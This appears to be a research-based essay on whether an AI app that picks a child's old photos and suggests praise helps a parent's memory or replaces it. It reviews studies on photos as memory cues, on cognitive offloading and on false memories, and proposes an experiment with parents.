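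A few accounts from real relationships describe different reactions. Collins mentions a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. In *From Content to Strategy*, a woman called Kelly describes learning that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her. Kelly almost cried, because she thought her mother "was working so hard to get closer to me".

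## Whether the assistant aids a parent's memory or replaces it

People might think better of a mother who used AI to praise her daughter if it helped her remember more about the girl. Mayer says it did, because Dazzle found kindergarten projects she had forgotten. Many of her critics assumed she had relied on the app instead of her own memory. Psychologists study both possibilities under different names.

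A retrieval cue is something, such as a photo, that helps a person recall a memory they already have. A father who sees a picture of a cardboard castle may remember that the glue ran out and his son cried, neither of which the picture shows. Cognitive offloading is using a tool to reduce how much one has to remember or think. A father offloads when he photographs the castle so that he can throw it away, or when he lets an app decide that his son is "creative" and copies the word onto a slide.

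Either process could produce the same slide, but the father's memory might show which had happened. If a photo worked as a cue, he should be able to add things the app didn't tell him, and still remember some of them weeks later without the app. If he offloaded the task, he would know little more than what was on the screen, and would probably soon forget that too. An app could also do both in a single answer, with a photo that revives a memory and an adjective that saves him from thinking of his own.

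### What old photos bring back

Much of the evidence on photos as memory cues comes from SenseCam, a small camera worn round the neck that takes pictures automatically. In *Supporting older and younger adults' memory for recent everyday events*, Mair, Poirier and Conway (2017) gave it to 21 adults aged 18 to 32 and 21 aged 65 to 78, who recorded ordinary events such as a trip to the supermarket. Two weeks later, they described up to 12 of these events aloud. For some events they had only a title and a date, and for others they also went through all the camera's pictures of the event.

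The researchers counted only information that people did not simply read off a picture. People gave 38% more information with the pictures in random order than with no pictures, and 59% more with the pictures in the right order. The researchers found no clear difference between the age groups in how much the pictures helped. Going through so many pictures may make people spend longer on an event, which could explain part of the gain. But in *Memory for staged events*, another pair of experiments by the same team, pictures increased the number of details people recalled even compared with thinking about the event.

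Recalling a fact about the past is different from reliving it. *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (Sellen, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) reports a study in which 19 students wore a SenseCam for two days and took memory tests about three and ten days later. Ten of them returned after four months. The students wrote down what they had done, looked at some pictures and then added to their accounts. For each event, they noted whether they could re-experience it in their mind's eye or just knew that it must have happened.

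Students relived more events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing another student's. This benefit seemed to shrink as they forgot the days. But the pictures helped them work out what must have happened about as well after four months as after three days. The experiment has weaknesses, since wearing an odd camera made the days more memorable before anyone saw a picture, and the researchers couldn't check whether the events the students described were real.

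The distinction is still useful for Mayer's case. A labelled photo could tell her that her daughter once invented a device for snakes, even if she had no memory of it. She called the projects "forgotten", but doesn't seem to have said whether seeing them helped her remember the day itself or only the fact that her daughter had made them.

Looking at pictures can also help people remember later. In *The effects of end-of-day picture review and a sensor-based picture capture procedure* (2011), students wore a SenseCam for five days and reviewed some of their pictures on two of the evenings. Mair and colleagues report that the students said more about those two days when they saw pictures from them up to eight weeks later.

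Mayer's daughter was in fourth grade, about four years after kindergarten, and few studies cover a gap that long. The closest evidence comes from HippoCamera, a phone app whose users film a short clip of an event, describe the event aloud and replay the clip later. According to the University of Toronto's *Smartphone app designed by U of T researchers can significantly improve memory*, regular users recalled over 50% more detail about events they had replayed than about events they had only recorded, up to six months afterwards.

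Hong, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the longevity of real-world memory following a smartphone intervention*, tested 13 older adults three and a half to six years after they had used HippoCamera. Each participant watched 40 old clips and rated how strongly they recollected the events. People gave higher ratings to filmed events than to events they had only put in their calendars, even if they had never replayed the clip during the original study. Only four people did the calendar test, and filming an event may itself make it more memorable. But a good cue can apparently still revive a memory after a gap as long as Mayer's.

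Photos can also help people with severe memory loss. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a review, describes a patient with amnesia for whom SenseCam improved memory in both the short and long term, while a written diary helped only in the short term. The result is a reason to ask whether reading an AI summary helps parents remember as well as seeing the photos behind it, though one patient can't show how healthy parents remember.

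An app that brings back some memories may make others harder to recall. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, showed people objects at places around a university campus, then used photos to have them practise recalling half the objects from half the places. People later remembered the practised objects better, but they remembered the other objects from the same places worse than objects from places they hadn't practised at all. If this also happens with family memories, a mother who goes over two kindergarten projects might find it harder to recall a third, at least for a while. A parent who scrolls through a whole album would run less risk of this than one who sees only an app's selection.

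### What saving a photo costs

The best-known evidence for offloading is Henkel's (2013) *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, in which 27 students were led past 30 museum objects and told to photograph half and only look at the rest. The next day, they correctly answered 55% of questions about visual details of the objects they had photographed, compared with 64% for those they had only looked at. They were also slightly less likely to recognise the photographed objects, but taking a photo made no difference when they had to list objects from memory.

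In the first experiment, taking the photo used up some of the time for looking. Henkel therefore gave another 46 students 25 seconds to look at each object, including those they would then photograph. They still got only 38% of details right for objects they had photographed whole, compared with 44% for those they had only looked at. But taking a photo did not lower their scores when they zoomed in on one part of the object. They then got 46% right, and remembered the rest of the object just as well as that part.

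Several later experiments have found the same memory impairment. In *The cost of saving* (Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman, 2025), 38 students tried to pick out artworks they had seen from sets of three similar images. They recognised 78% of the works they had only viewed, 65% of those they had photographed with a borrowed tablet and 63% of those they had photographed with their own phones. Screenshots reduced recognition even more. In a second study, students recognised 54% of the works they had screenshotted, compared with 76% of those they had viewed.

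*Photographic Memory* (Barasch, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) is the main exception. It describes an experiment in which some visitors to a museum exhibit could photograph whatever they liked, while others had no camera. Among nearly 300 people, those with cameras later recognised 66.5% of the objects in a test, compared with 59.8% for those without, even though nobody had looked at their photos beforehand. In an online version, people who could take pictures remembered more of what they saw but less of what a guide said. Choosing what to photograph seems to make people look harder and listen less. Parents usually choose their own photos, so this experiment is closer to family life than Henkel's, in which students followed instructions.

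Researchers also disagree about whether offloading is the right explanation. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven experiments on screenshots with 892 students, and memory was worse for the screenshotted images in all of them. The effect was no larger when students expected to review the screenshots before a test a month away than when they expected the test that day, though it should have been if they were relying on their phones to remember. Taking screenshots should also have helped them on other tasks if it freed up mental effort, but it gave them almost no advantage. Fabrizio and colleagues think it more likely that people stop paying attention once they have captured something.

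These experiments measured memory for pictures that people never looked at again. Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that reviewing a few deliberately taken screenshots would probably help memory, as other kinds of rehearsal do. This is a point in Mayer's favour. If photographing a child's drawing weakens a parent's memory of it, an app could reverse some of that loss by bringing back the photo years later, when many parents would otherwise never see it again.

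### Letting the app find the words

Photo experiments can't show what happens when a parent asks AI to do the describing. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, reports a closer test, in which 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, and remembering exact words is a narrow test. But the result fits the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

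A mother doesn't need to memorise her slide, and accepting the word "creative" from an app wouldn't make her forget what she presumably already knew about her daughter. But it could keep her from searching her memory for a particular afternoon when her daughter was creative, and that search is good practice at remembering. Three adjectives are also poor memory cues, because a word like "empathetic" could refer to any of a hundred occasions.

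The projects are much better cues. Mayer also added a few points of her own. Dazzle probably prompted her memory if she thought of them after seeing the old projects. If she already had them in mind, they show only that she didn't leave the whole job to the app.

### When the prompt is wrong

A cue can also create false memories. Mair and colleagues describe an experiment by St. Jacques and Schacter in which people looked at SenseCam pictures two days after a museum tour. They later recognised more of what they had seen, but also falsely recognised more things they hadn't. Real photos can correct mistakes too. Mair and colleagues give the example of a person who changes "a black dog" to "a brown dog" after seeing the pictures.

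Altered images are riskier. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people a set of photos, and later either the same photos again or versions that AI had edited or turned into video. People who saw AI videos made from edited photos reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those memories.

Dazzle, as Mayer describes it, selects and describes real photos, so it wouldn't show her a project that never existed. Its descriptions could still mislead her, because a real photo can make a false story more convincing. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Lindsay and colleagues asked 45 students to try to remember three events from their school days, one of which the researchers had made up. About half the students also got a genuine class photo from the right year. Those students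 were much more likely than the others to report memories of the invented event, although the photo didn't show it.

Those researchers set out to mislead people, while an app would do so only by accident, but such an accident is easy to imagine with identical twins. If Dazzle credited one girl with her sister's project, their mother would see a real photo of a real project and might "remember" the wrong daughter making it. Mayer says Dazzle told the girls apart. But a parent who had forgotten a project would struggle to check that from memory, and should ask the child or look for a name on the work.

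### An experiment with parents

To test both accounts, researchers could recruit 300 parents of children aged eight to eleven and ask each to write down, without help, everything they remember about the child's first year at school. A week later, they would randomly divide the parents into three groups of 100 and ask everyone for three bullet points on what makes their child special. One group would work unaided. Another would look through 20 photos from that year that software had picked from the parent's phone. The third would read an AI summary of 20 photos picked the same way, without seeing the photos.

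Parents should be able to stop whenever they like, because one way offloading could reduce what they remember is by leading them to finish early. The researchers would record each parent's time to check whether any benefit of the photos came only from spending longer on the task.

Six weeks later, the parents would describe their child and the first school year again, without a phone or notes. Raters who didn't know each parent's group would count the specific memories that were new since the first session, excluding anything visible in the photos or stated in the summary. Where possible, they would check these memories against the other parent's account or an old school report. They would also look for mistakes in the AI summaries and count how many parents now repeated them as memories.

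If photos work as cues, parents who saw them should have more new memories after six weeks than parents who worked unaided. If reading a summary leads to offloading, parents who read one might write good bullet points on the day but later recall no more than the unaided group, or less. With 100 parents in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fairly modest difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

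A fourth group could get both the photos and the summary, which is probably closest to how Mayer used Dazzle. If these parents remembered less than those who saw only the photos, it would be better for the app to show parents the photos and let them choose the adjectives.
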